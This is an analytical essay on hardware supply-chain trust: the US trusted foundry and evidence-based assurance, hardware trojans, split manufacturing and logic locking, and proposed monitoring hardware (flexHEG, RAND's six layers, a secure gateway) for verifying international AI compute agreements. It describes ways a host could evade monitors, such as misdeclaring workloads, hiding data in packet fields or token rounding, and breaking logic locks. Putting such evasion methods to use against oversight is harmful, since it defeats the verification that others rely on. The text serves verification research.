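A 2012 Department of Defense instruction made trusted suppliers compulsory for chips designed, made or adapted for a particular military use. Most military electronics fall outside this rule. Coleman (2023) reports in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* that the vast majority of the department's chips are ordinary commercial parts, and that most of the companies making them have some of their supply chain overseas. Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities.

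The panel found that the trusted foundry mainly protects secrets. The programme assumes that good commercial practice keeps chips free of alterations, but it does not verify this. The panel thought it was reasonable to assume that cleared employees had not sabotaged the process, but impossible to prove it. The panel then rated the risk at each stage of making a custom chip.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of disclosure |
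|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the weapons programme |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on the weapons programme |
| Mask-making | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration | High | Depends on the weapons programme |

According to this assessment, the department had concentrated its efforts on the two safest stages. A cleared foundry will manufacture any trojan already in the design, whether it came from a purchased block or from corrupted design software. Purchased blocks are also hard to check. One military programme for satellite-navigation receivers required its suppliers to hand over all design information, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from including some critical blocks. Government evaluators therefore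 had only a limited ability to rebuild and verify the design.

The low rating for fabrication is debatable. The panel thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter an advanced chip at the foundry without detection. Perez and Pagliarini quickly added working trojans to a finished layout, but they did not have to get the altered files past a real plant's controls, so their experiment does not refute the panel's view. The known field cases support the panel's ranking, because neither the typewriters nor the pagers involved altered silicon.

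### The sale of IBM's plants

In 2014, IBM decided to leave chip manufacturing and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business. GlobalFoundries' main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment. According to Blessing, the Pentagon then reassigned IBM's contract to the American arm of GlobalFoundries, with yearly renewals possible until 2023.

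In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing processes finer than 12 nm, which left the Pentagon without a trusted source of the most advanced chips. The next year the company sold its plant in East Fishkill, New York, to ON Semiconductor. The plant was not accredited under its new owner until October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

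GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process gained accreditation on 31 March 2023. That August, Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything finer, and 12 nm still appears to be the most advanced accredited process. In September 2023, GlobalFoundries won a new ten-year contract for chips at 12 nm and larger. To obtain chips made on finer processes, the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for a project called Secure Enclave.

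A treaty could face the same kind of disruption, because its instruments may need replacement chips for decades, and in that time a trusted plant can change owners or drop a process for commercial reasons. Buying enough chips at the start, as Tolk recommends, removes this dependence on the plant. The 12 nm limit matters much less for a treaty than for the Pentagon, because warhead instruments need little computing power and older, larger circuits are easier to inspect.

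### Zero trust and measured evidence

By 2017, the Pentagon's advisers were looking for alternatives. According to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*, a Defense Science Board task force judged a government-owned foundry too expensive and wanted access to advanced commercial foundries through a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust.

The slogan for this approach was "zero trust", a term from computer networks, where it means that no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. For chips, it means treating every supplier as a possible adversary and checking what it delivers. The National Defense Industrial Association (2021) warned that the necessary techniques still needed to be demonstrated and proven before the Pentagon wrote them into its purchasing rules.

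The Pentagon's main attempt to put the idea into practice was microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Chip plants already record large amounts of data to control quality, and some of it could reveal tampering. For example, an unexplained delay in a batch's progress might mean that someone had altered it. Coleman contrasts this method, which is based on trust in data, with the trusted foundry, which is based on trust in people.

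A pilot project put three military chip designs through the process at Intel and GlobalFoundries plants. Nearly all the data the government wanted already existed. The pilot also exposed previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But companies' reluctance to share proprietary information was a major barrier, and reviewers struggled with the volume of files. The pilot covered only the lowest of the government's three levels of assurance and did not include packaging.

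The Pentagon and a congressional committee disagreed about how much proof the new method needed. The Pentagon told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until the method had proved at least as protective as the trusted foundry. The committee replied that this could be an insurmountable hurdle, since proving any security model is fundamentally difficult. The committee's objection was reasonable, because nobody had measured how well the trusted foundry prevents alterations either. Coleman's panel recommended using both the new method and the trusted foundry. It objected to the word "quantifiable", arguing that evidence can support a judgement about a chip but cannot quantify that judgement.

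The Department of Defense has since adopted a similar position. Its instruction *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), dated 27 June, refers to "evidence-based assurance". It allows three routes to assurance: an accredited supplier, evidence about the chip, or another risk-based method that a senior official approves. Custom chips must still come from accredited suppliers when these are available.

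The programme continues in 2026 as one of several options. In August, the NSA published two reports on threats to custom chips, including a catalogue of 18 categories of compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Under the new guidance, as summarised on the blog of Rambus, which sells chip security technology, weapons programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add further checks if any stage takes place outside the accredited chain.

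### Matching the checks to the harm

The amount of checking depends on how much damage a corrupted chip could do. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets three levels of assurance for FPGAs and custom chips. At level 1, a failure would reduce a US capability, but essential military operations could continue. At level 2, the consequences would be grave, but backups could take over. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the government's existence or spread across many other military systems.

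Each level also specifies which attacks a programme must guard against. The NSA grades an attack by what it requires, including how many points of access it needs, whether the technology already exists, and whether it takes a small investment or a national effort. It also grades how useful the attack would be, which depends partly on whether the attacker can aim it at a particular system. The NSA has published separate guides to FPGA protection, including one for level 3 in June 2023 and a revised one for level 1 in May 2024.

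A component can have a lower level than the system it belongs to. In a level 3 aircraft, a component whose failure would cause only an acceptable loss of performance can drop to level 2, and one whose failure would have a negligible effect can drop to level 1. But a component must not have a lower level than any other component to which it has an unfiltered connection. The NSA gives the example of a simple power distribution circuit, which may seem unimportant but could be used by an attacker to cause a catastrophe.

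The rule about connections would suit a treaty instrument. In Kütt and Glaser's prototype, for example, the analog-to-digital converter would need the same level of assurance as the processor it feeds. The levels would be harder to transfer, because they measure harm to one government. A host would grade a component by the secrets it could leak, while a monitor would grade it by its ability to cause a false pass. The simplest joint rule would be to apply the stricter grade.

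### When several suppliers work together

Accreditation examines one supplier at a time, but two corrupt suppliers can do more together than either can alone. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 30 June 2025, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues propose a way to compare groups of colluding suppliers. They score the threat from 0 to 10, starting at 10 with every relevant supplier involved, and then remove one supplier at a time.

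For hardware trojans, the relevant suppliers are the designer, the integrator (who combines purchased blocks with the rest of the design) and the manufacturer. Removing the manufacturer lowers the threat score from 10 to 8, while removing the designer instead lowers it to 6. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that almost never occurs. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. They also regard testing as critical, since a corrupt tester could let altered chips through.

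The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they only rank the threats. A score of 8 does not mean that an attack is a third more likely than one scored 6. The ranking can also change with the type of trojan. For example, a manufacturer who swaps dopants or replaces one cell with another that looks the same adds no circuitry.

The method is still useful for a treaty because it shows why an instrument supplied by the host is so hard to trust. Companies in a commercial supply chain usually have different owners and would have to conspire to cheat. A host government may be able to direct every company in its own country, including the tester, so the monitor should start from a score of 10. Moving any stage out of the host's control lowers the threat, and on this scale moving design lowers it more than moving manufacture. Joint design therefore protects the monitor even if the host's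 foundry makes the chip, but the silicon must still be inspected.

### Using a foundry without trusting it

Engineers have also looked for ways to use an untrusted foundry safely. In 2005, the Defense Science Board suggested hiding a circuit's true function among large amounts of confusing logic. Two later methods also limit what the foundry knows, and a third leaves it less room to make changes.

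In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The trusted plant can be less advanced because the upper wires are wider. The first foundry sees the cells but not all the connections between them, which makes it harder for the foundry to find the right place for a trojan. However, design software usually puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short, so the foundry can guess many of the missing connections from the cells' positions. The wafers also have to travel between the plants, which adds another custody problem.

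Logic locking adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key. The chip works properly only after its owner loads the correct key following manufacture, so the foundry makes the circuit without knowing exactly what it will do.

Rekhi and colleagues describe several ways to defeat the lock. An attacker who has a working chip and can read its internal registers can use software to search for an input that makes two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip and discards every key that gives a different output from the chip's. Each test can eliminate many keys, so a long key does not guarantee safety. A foundry without a working chip may still recognise parts of the locked circuit from designs it has made before.

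In layout hardening, which does not rely on secrecy, the designer either packs the cells and wires so tightly that little room remains for extra logic or, as Trippel and colleagues proposed, surrounds sensitive wires with guard wires. But every chip needs some free space for its wiring, and crowding can slow the signals.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel and colleagues, describes a large exercise that tested how far hardening can go on a modern 7 nm process. Four competing blue teams, with 23 chip designers between them, hardened a set of layouts, and a red team of three specialists tried to insert trojans. The defenders had to meet the usual timing and manufacturing rules, so they could not fill every gap. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the red team could exploit. Hardening can still make an attack slower and easier to notice, which matters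 if the attacker is a foundry employee who has only a short time with the files, but a monitor could not treat a hardened layout as proof that nothing had been changed.

Split manufacturing and logic locking depend on the foundry not knowing the whole circuit. When two governments share a design, each has all the files, and a dishonest one could give its own foundry the missing connections, or the key if it held one. Hiding the design therefore helps against a foundry that neither side controls, or against an employee acting alone, but not against a treaty party that controls the foundry. Hardening remains useful in both cases because it works even when the attacker knows the design. Logic locking would also give the parties another secret to manage in a machine that both want to keep simple.

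### A foundry that only one side trusts

The features that lead the Pentagon to trust a foundry would give Russia or China reason to suspect it. Its employees hold US security clearances, its chips move under US custody, and its business depends partly on government contracts. Another state would see these as signs that Washington could have chips altered secretly. An American monitor would distrust a Russian state foundry for the same reasons. Accreditation by one treaty party cannot reassure the other, so the parties need a different arrangement.

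A foundry in a third country would give neither party direct control. VNIITF's engineers made a similar suggestion when they advised buying common parts from several makers on the open market, but they did not propose a neutral foundry for custom chips. It would be difficult to find a country that both sides consider neutral and that has the right plant. Both parties' intelligence services would have a reason to recruit someone there, and neither party could control security on the site. Split manufacturing and logic locking would be most useful here, because the foundry would not already have the complete design.

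**Joint observation of production.** The joint development that MacArthur and colleagues recommend for instruments could extend to their chips. But watching a chip plant would reveal less than watching someone assemble a circuit board, because the important work happens inside closed machines at a scale too small to see. Observers could guard the masks and wafers, and both parties could receive the production data that the Pentagon wants to use for its own chips. Both would then see any unexplained delay. But the data would come from the plant under suspicion, and in the American pilot companies were reluctant to share it even with their own government.

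Britain and Norway built separate prototypes from a joint design, although both used commercial chips. Polack and colleagues propose that the parties supply alternating modules of one instrument. In a stricter version, each party would make its own copy of the critical chip, and the instrument would show a green light only if both copies agreed. A dishonest host would then have to corrupt the monitor's chip as well as its own to get a false pass. The host could keep both chips after the measurement to prevent the monitor's chip from carrying secrets away.

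This arrangement still has weaknesses. The host would want to certify the monitor's chip in private and could swap it then, so the monitor would need a way to recognise its own chip afterwards. Shielding would also have to stop the monitor's chip from transmitting during the measurement. If the two chips gave different results, the monitor might accuse the host of presenting a dummy warhead, while the host might accuse the monitor of building a chip that rejects genuine warheads.

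Kouzes and Fuller suggested using an older generation of processor, and Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around one. Their argument depends partly on the age of the chips, but a new chip made with an old process would also have features large enough to examine. The parties could design a small chip without look-alike cells, have it made in any plant that offers the process, and choose samples at random for each side to take apart.

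The last option seems the most promising for a warhead instrument because it replaces trust in the foundry with an inspection that either side can repeat. It has little downside, since the instrument can be slow. The inspection would still have to include the wiring and the dopants. The same approach cannot work for a product that needs the newest manufacturing process, such as an AI accelerator.

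## Proposed monitoring hardware for AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU, built for training and running AI models. Researchers have drafted agreements to limit what these chips compute, but states have not accepted any such limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Seven would place inspectors on site, and four would also use monitoring hardware, both on the chips and outside them.

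Inspectors alone are not enough, because the racks, cables and cooling equipment they can see in a data centre do not reveal what the chips are computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an owner who declares that 80 per cent of a facility serves customers and 20 per cent trains models, when all of it is working on one large training run. The owner could also present successive parts of one run as several unrelated small ones. Watching a single accelerator would not reveal either deception, because each one on its own appears only to be multiplying large tables of numbers.

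An inspector could find out by reading the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Companies and governments guard these closely, so the two parties have much the same conflict as in a warhead inspection. The AI literature usually calls the host the "Prover" and the monitor the "Verifier".

Ammann and Dalrymple note in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that software alone could in theory verify some claims about AI. One method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But a proof about one computation does not show that the owner ran no others, and ruling that out requires evidence from the machines.

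### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne call their proposal, which the British government research agency ARIA commissioned, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each accelerator and its memory sit in a sealed case called the secure enclosure, though one case could hold several accelerators. The case also contains a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary chip between the accelerator and the outside world.

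Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the guarantee processor. The processor can then treat the accelerator as an untrusted black box. The network card that links the accelerator to others is a practical place for the processor, because data-centre owners can already replace that card with another maker's.

The owner's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of memory or sending a result to another chip. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of each result to check that the accelerator did what the software declared. It uses these records to determine whether the whole job complied with the agreed rule, then signs a certificate containing only that conclusion.

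One possible rule would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of all the accelerators whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a count of each one's operations. It attaches the list to everything it sends, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each accelerator. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, the first would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up only about 30 megabytes.

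An owner might try to evade the limit on operations per run by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back later as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying data of unexplained origin before admitting it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

The choice of enclosure depends on the agreement's purpose. A tamper-evident case shows afterwards that someone opened it, which is enough if the monitor only wants to know how the host has used its chips and can inspect them regularly. If the rules have to hold even after the host openly abandons the agreement, the case must permanently disable the accelerator when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat even the best available cases of this kind, which are often called tamper-proof.

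A case that responds to tampering is also harder to build. Its sensors need a battery to keep working when someone cuts the power, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. Accelerators give off as much as 1,200 watts each, so air or coolant has to pass through the case wall. Repairs are a problem with either type of case, because technicians who open cases often have many chances to tamper with the contents. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used about 16,000 accelerators and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones.

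Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that deploying flexHEG could take two to four years if owners can add it to existing machines without much difficulty. Building it into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier AI. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. A feasibility review from April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still lists flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development, along with on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches, so the 2027 target looks out of reach.

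### Trojans in the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor could itself contain a trojan. Petrie and Aarne are especially concerned about states that help to design the system, since they could leave subtle weaknesses in it, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one type of laser. A trojan might issue false certificates for the host or leak its secrets. It might also sabotage the accelerators, and a hidden off-switch in every guarantee processor could shut down a country's AI industry. Sabotage is a much smaller worry in a warhead inspection, where the parties lose a measurement if an instrument breaks down.

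Petrie and Aarne's main defence is to publish the full design of the guarantee processor, which is simple enough to disclose without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Any party could then compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to check, or running the same program on processors from different manufacturers and comparing the outputs. Using more processors gives more protection against a false certificate, but it also gives a saboteur more places to hide a trojan.

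Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extend this to rival blocs of states. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The blocs could also make the enclosures for each other's accelerators, which would give each a reason to build enclosures that the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips. They expect duplication to be affordable, perhaps raising the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

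The proposal also calls for representatives of each bloc to be present throughout production. The overseers would send chips to randomly chosen test sites and give each buyer a random assortment, so that nobody could direct an altered batch to a particular customer. About one finished device in 1,000 would undergo extensive testing. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the sample would include at least one 63 per cent of the time.

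That figure is too favourable for a well-hidden trojan, because Aarne and Petrie would allow the laboratory to image only some of the sampled devices, and ordinary tests are likely to miss a rare trigger. If the laboratory imaged one sample in ten, the chance of imaging an altered chip would fall to about 10 per cent. They conclude that even imperfect oversight would make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for an altered batch but less so for a flaw in the shared design, which guarding the factory would not reveal.

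### The six-layer scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, assumes that any one method may fail and proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of accelerators for months. The table shows which chips the monitor has to trust in each layer.

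| Layer | Evidence | Chips the monitor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in accelerators | Signed records of the code, data and models used | The accelerators and the processors that control them |
| 2. Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The taps and the chips that analyse the samples |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus repeats of declared work | The sensors and the chips that analyse the readings |
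| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | None |
| 5. Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | None |
| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | None in the host's data centre |

The first layer gives the most precise evidence but depends on the least trustworthy chips. Accelerator designers favour speed over security, and their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Baker and colleagues think such flaws probably cannot be repaired once the chips are in use. Replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

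Network taps monitor an accelerator's communications without modifying the accelerator itself. The links between accelerators, and between an accelerator and its memory, carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the machine. Links between servers are slower and more standardised but reveal less. Even on these links, a tap recording 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from such samples that the machines ran only the declared program.

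Analog sensors, such as power meters, are a cruder way to monitor accelerators. The monitor estimates how much electricity the declared work should need and compares that with the meter reading. If the accelerators draw more power than expected, or seem unusually slow, they may also be doing undeclared work. The monitor also repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work on its own chips to check whether the results match. A small amount of undeclared work could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

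For the taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that all parties share and perhaps develop together. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them, take apart a random sample and limit what they can transmit. The monitor would use suppliers it trusts and regularly inspect the seals. The analysis could take place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the monitor supplies and operates inside a space the host guards. The host would supervise the operators and check everything leaving the space, including signals. With these safeguards, neither side has to rely on the other's inspection of the chips.

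Baker and colleagues treat hardware trojans as a problem for every technical layer. They note that research often assumes the designer is honest and the factory is suspect, but a treaty monitor may trust neither. The monitor would have to strip and scan a random sample of chips, compare them with the claimed layout, and check that layout for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues also mention the US trusted foundry programme as a source of chips, although it would reassure only one side.

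One proposal for speeding up destructive inspection is to strip each of several identical chips down to a different layer and image them all at once. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so one complete examination could consume 100 accelerators, or $3 million at $30,000 each. That expense would be prohibitive for most warhead instruments but is affordable for a large AI agreement.

The personnel-based layers could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems, including how to check a scanned layout against the designer's source code. Efe and colleagues have since recovered readable code from netlists, but only for fairly small circuits.

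### A gateway without shared trust

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveyed ways to check a chip from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to design a monitor that needs no processor trusted by both parties. The design builds partly on the "digital perimeters" around data centres described in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

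The proposed Secure Gateway Device sits where a data centre's cables connect to outside networks. A processor that the monitor trusts computes a hash of each group of data packets entering or leaving. The monitor receives only the hashes, while the host must keep the data. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random, and the host must send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the declared work and checks the result. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

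The host might still smuggle information out through packet timing or little-used header fields. A unit called an active warden overwrites those fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random values, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each party therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers to produce the values.

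Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each party a copy of the light passing through the units it does not trust. The host can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the monitor. The monitor can check that the host's equipment has not altered the hashes on the way. A trojan that changed an output would therefore create a mismatch that the other side could see.

Cankaya and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they say that their design sidesteps the whole problem of supply-chain trojans. The monitor still relies on its hash processor, which would sit in the host's building for years and would need seals and custody like any other treaty instrument. The splitters also show only what travels through the fibres. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry information out of the building, and leave these to physical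 monitoring.

The largest known leak is through the AI system's own answers. Because of rounding differences, a repeated computation may not match the original exactly, and the host could use this slack to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). In a data centre with 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and some AI developers have published software that does so.

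The gateway makes it harder to export the results of a forbidden computation but does not stop the computation. It has been designed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What is easier than with warheads

There are enough accelerators to test many of them destructively. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, whereas Sandia built fewer than 24 sets of detectors for New START. If one accelerator in 1,000 contained a trojan that a laboratory could recognise, destructively testing 3,000 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, the samples would cost $90 million, which is small compared with the price of the data centres.

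Secretly training a large model would also require altering thousands of accelerators, whereas a single altered instrument can make a dummy warhead pass as real. An alteration that common is likely to turn up when inspectors check a sample of devices. Sampling protects the host less than the monitor because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device.

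Checks on AI accelerators can also use their actual workloads. Inspectors may test a warhead instrument only on unclassified sources, which a hidden switch might distinguish from real warheads. A guarantee processor instead recomputes random parts of the work the accelerator has just done, which the accelerator cannot predict. A trojan in the accelerator would therefore have no separate test to detect, though one in the guarantee processor could still falsify the check.

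The small number of manufacturers also makes production easier to monitor. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes monitoring memory and logic chips from production through packaging, testing and server assembly. According to its notes, however, China is developing its own supply chain.

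The concentration of accelerator production at TSMC makes it easier to count chips than to verify that they contain no trojans. A trojan introduced at TSMC could reach nearly every leading accelerator, and the monitoring chips too if TSMC made them. China is also unlikely to regard a Taiwanese company as neutral.

The monitoring chip does not have to come from the same factory as the accelerator. The parties could make it on an older process and inspect samples, as they could with a warhead instrument. This would suit a power meter, and perhaps a hash processor, since each has one fixed task. It would be harder for the full flexHEG design, because a chip that can check more is more complex and so harder to inspect. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, although they say less might do. Blackwell, announced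 in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, so the guarantee processor would need about a billion if transistor count scales with computing power.

### What is harder than with warheads

Blackwell has roughly 50 million times as many transistors as the 6502 in Kütt and Glaser's warhead prototype. It is made on TSMC's 4NP process, which is several generations newer than that of the 28 nm chip on which the Bochum team began to miss changes. At the speed of the Bochum trial, one microscope would need more than three years to image 800 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the largest area a single chip can cover. Using more chips and microscopes would shorten the imaging time but would not make look-alike cells easier to tell apart. Buyers of a finished accelerator cannot have those cells left out of the design.

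The monitor would also need a reference design to compare the images with. Hasan and colleagues were able to study an open-source Nvidia accelerator, but the designs of the company's data-centre chips are secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm chip companies less than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading design information, but a company whose rivals lack that information would probably still expect disclosure to harm it.

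Even a perfect inspection of the silicon would not cover the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. TRIS ran one agreed program, which inspectors could check with a hash. AI monitoring needs updates because the technology and the rules will change, and each update could add a hidden function after the hardware has passed inspection. FlexHEG would accept an update only with signatures from an agreed number of parties. This safeguard works only if they examine the update properly before signing. Some of a chip's startup code is permanent, so the owner cannot repair a flaw in it.

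Defences against triggers transfer least well from warhead monitoring to AI accelerators. VNIITF's engineers accepted that a processor might contain a trojan and tried to shield the processor from any signal that could activate it. An accelerator cannot be isolated in this way because it has to take in huge amounts of data, and a trigger could be a sentence in the training text or in a customer's question. The Secure Gateway Device records this incoming data but does not restrict it, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem to later work. A data centre also runs for years, so a rare trigger has far more time to occur than during a warhead measurement lasting a few minutes.

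### Whether layers can make up for a bad one

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the parties to a jointly trusted data centre would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. Building that confidence might take years of collaboration, but several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the accelerators themselves are insecure.

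Using several layers of monitoring helps because they fail for different reasons. A trojan that falsifies an accelerator's records does not change the electricity meter's readings or stop a whistleblower from coming forward. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to a chip's masks, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state that corrupted a chip this way would therefore risk one of them disclosing it.

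If three monitoring layers are independent and each misses a violation 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that one shared flaw defeats all three, the overall chance of a miss rises to 5.8 per cent. Removing the shared flaw would then reduce that chance more than adding another layer.

The six layers share some weaknesses. Taps and sensors both send their data to trusted chips for analysis, so a trojan in those chips could defeat both layers. The monitor may also want to repeat the host's work on the same model of accelerator, which could have the same trojan as the original. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the work to run on different hardware, and running it on chips from several suppliers to expose a trojan found in only one supplier's chips. Emulating an accelerator exactly in software would avoid the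 suspect chips, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times.

Taps and sensors also cannot detect activity in a data centre where nobody has installed them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. For those chips, the monitor would have to rely on custody records and the personnel-based layers. A state could weaken all the personnel-based layers by confining a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, and Baker and colleagues expect such groups to become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the work.

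Monitoring layers are most likely to compensate for a compromised one when they have different makers and rely on different kinds of evidence. One attacker might be able to corrupt two digital monitors from the same foundry, but a simple power meter and a report from an employee have almost nothing in common to corrupt. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the parties can shut down the whole facility if doubts remain. The monitoring party can then confirm that the building is drawing almost no power without trusting any of the accelerators inside, though the host would lose all use of them.

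No state has yet tried to defeat any of these arrangements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test some of the same mechanisms before governments negotiate an AI agreement, since they already want to know where accelerators go.

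## Location checks on AI chips and the backdoor dispute

The United States is close to requiring by law that exported AI accelerators have a feature for checking their location. American officials want to know whether chips sold to other countries end up in China. Chinese officials have cited the idea of location checks as a reason to suspect that American chips contain backdoors.

In the terms used for warhead inspections, the US Commerce Department is the monitor and the owner of an exported chip is the host. An American company designs the chip, and the host keeps it for years. The host has to worry that the designer hid something in the chip, and the monitor has to worry that the host will tamper with it.

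### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill of the same name a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that exporting advanced chips requires confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

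In June 2026, Huizenga proposed the measure again as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered data-centre chip sent to a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

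The definition of a mechanism covers periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, software or firmware checks that exchange timed signals with a trusted server, and anything else that gives the Commerce Department significant confidence. The first two need no new function in the chip. The amendment also gives the department no mandate to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware.

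Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the deadlines in the committee's version with those in the May 2025 version. The table adds the deadlines in the June amendment. All periods run from enactment.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, optional |
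| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The June text also calls for a report to Congress within 210 days and draft regulations within 270. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027. Stronger checks based on the first assessment could come as late as December 2030.

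Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also objects that audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day, so some visits should be random or at very short notice. The amendment neither prevents the department from ordering such visits nor requires it to.

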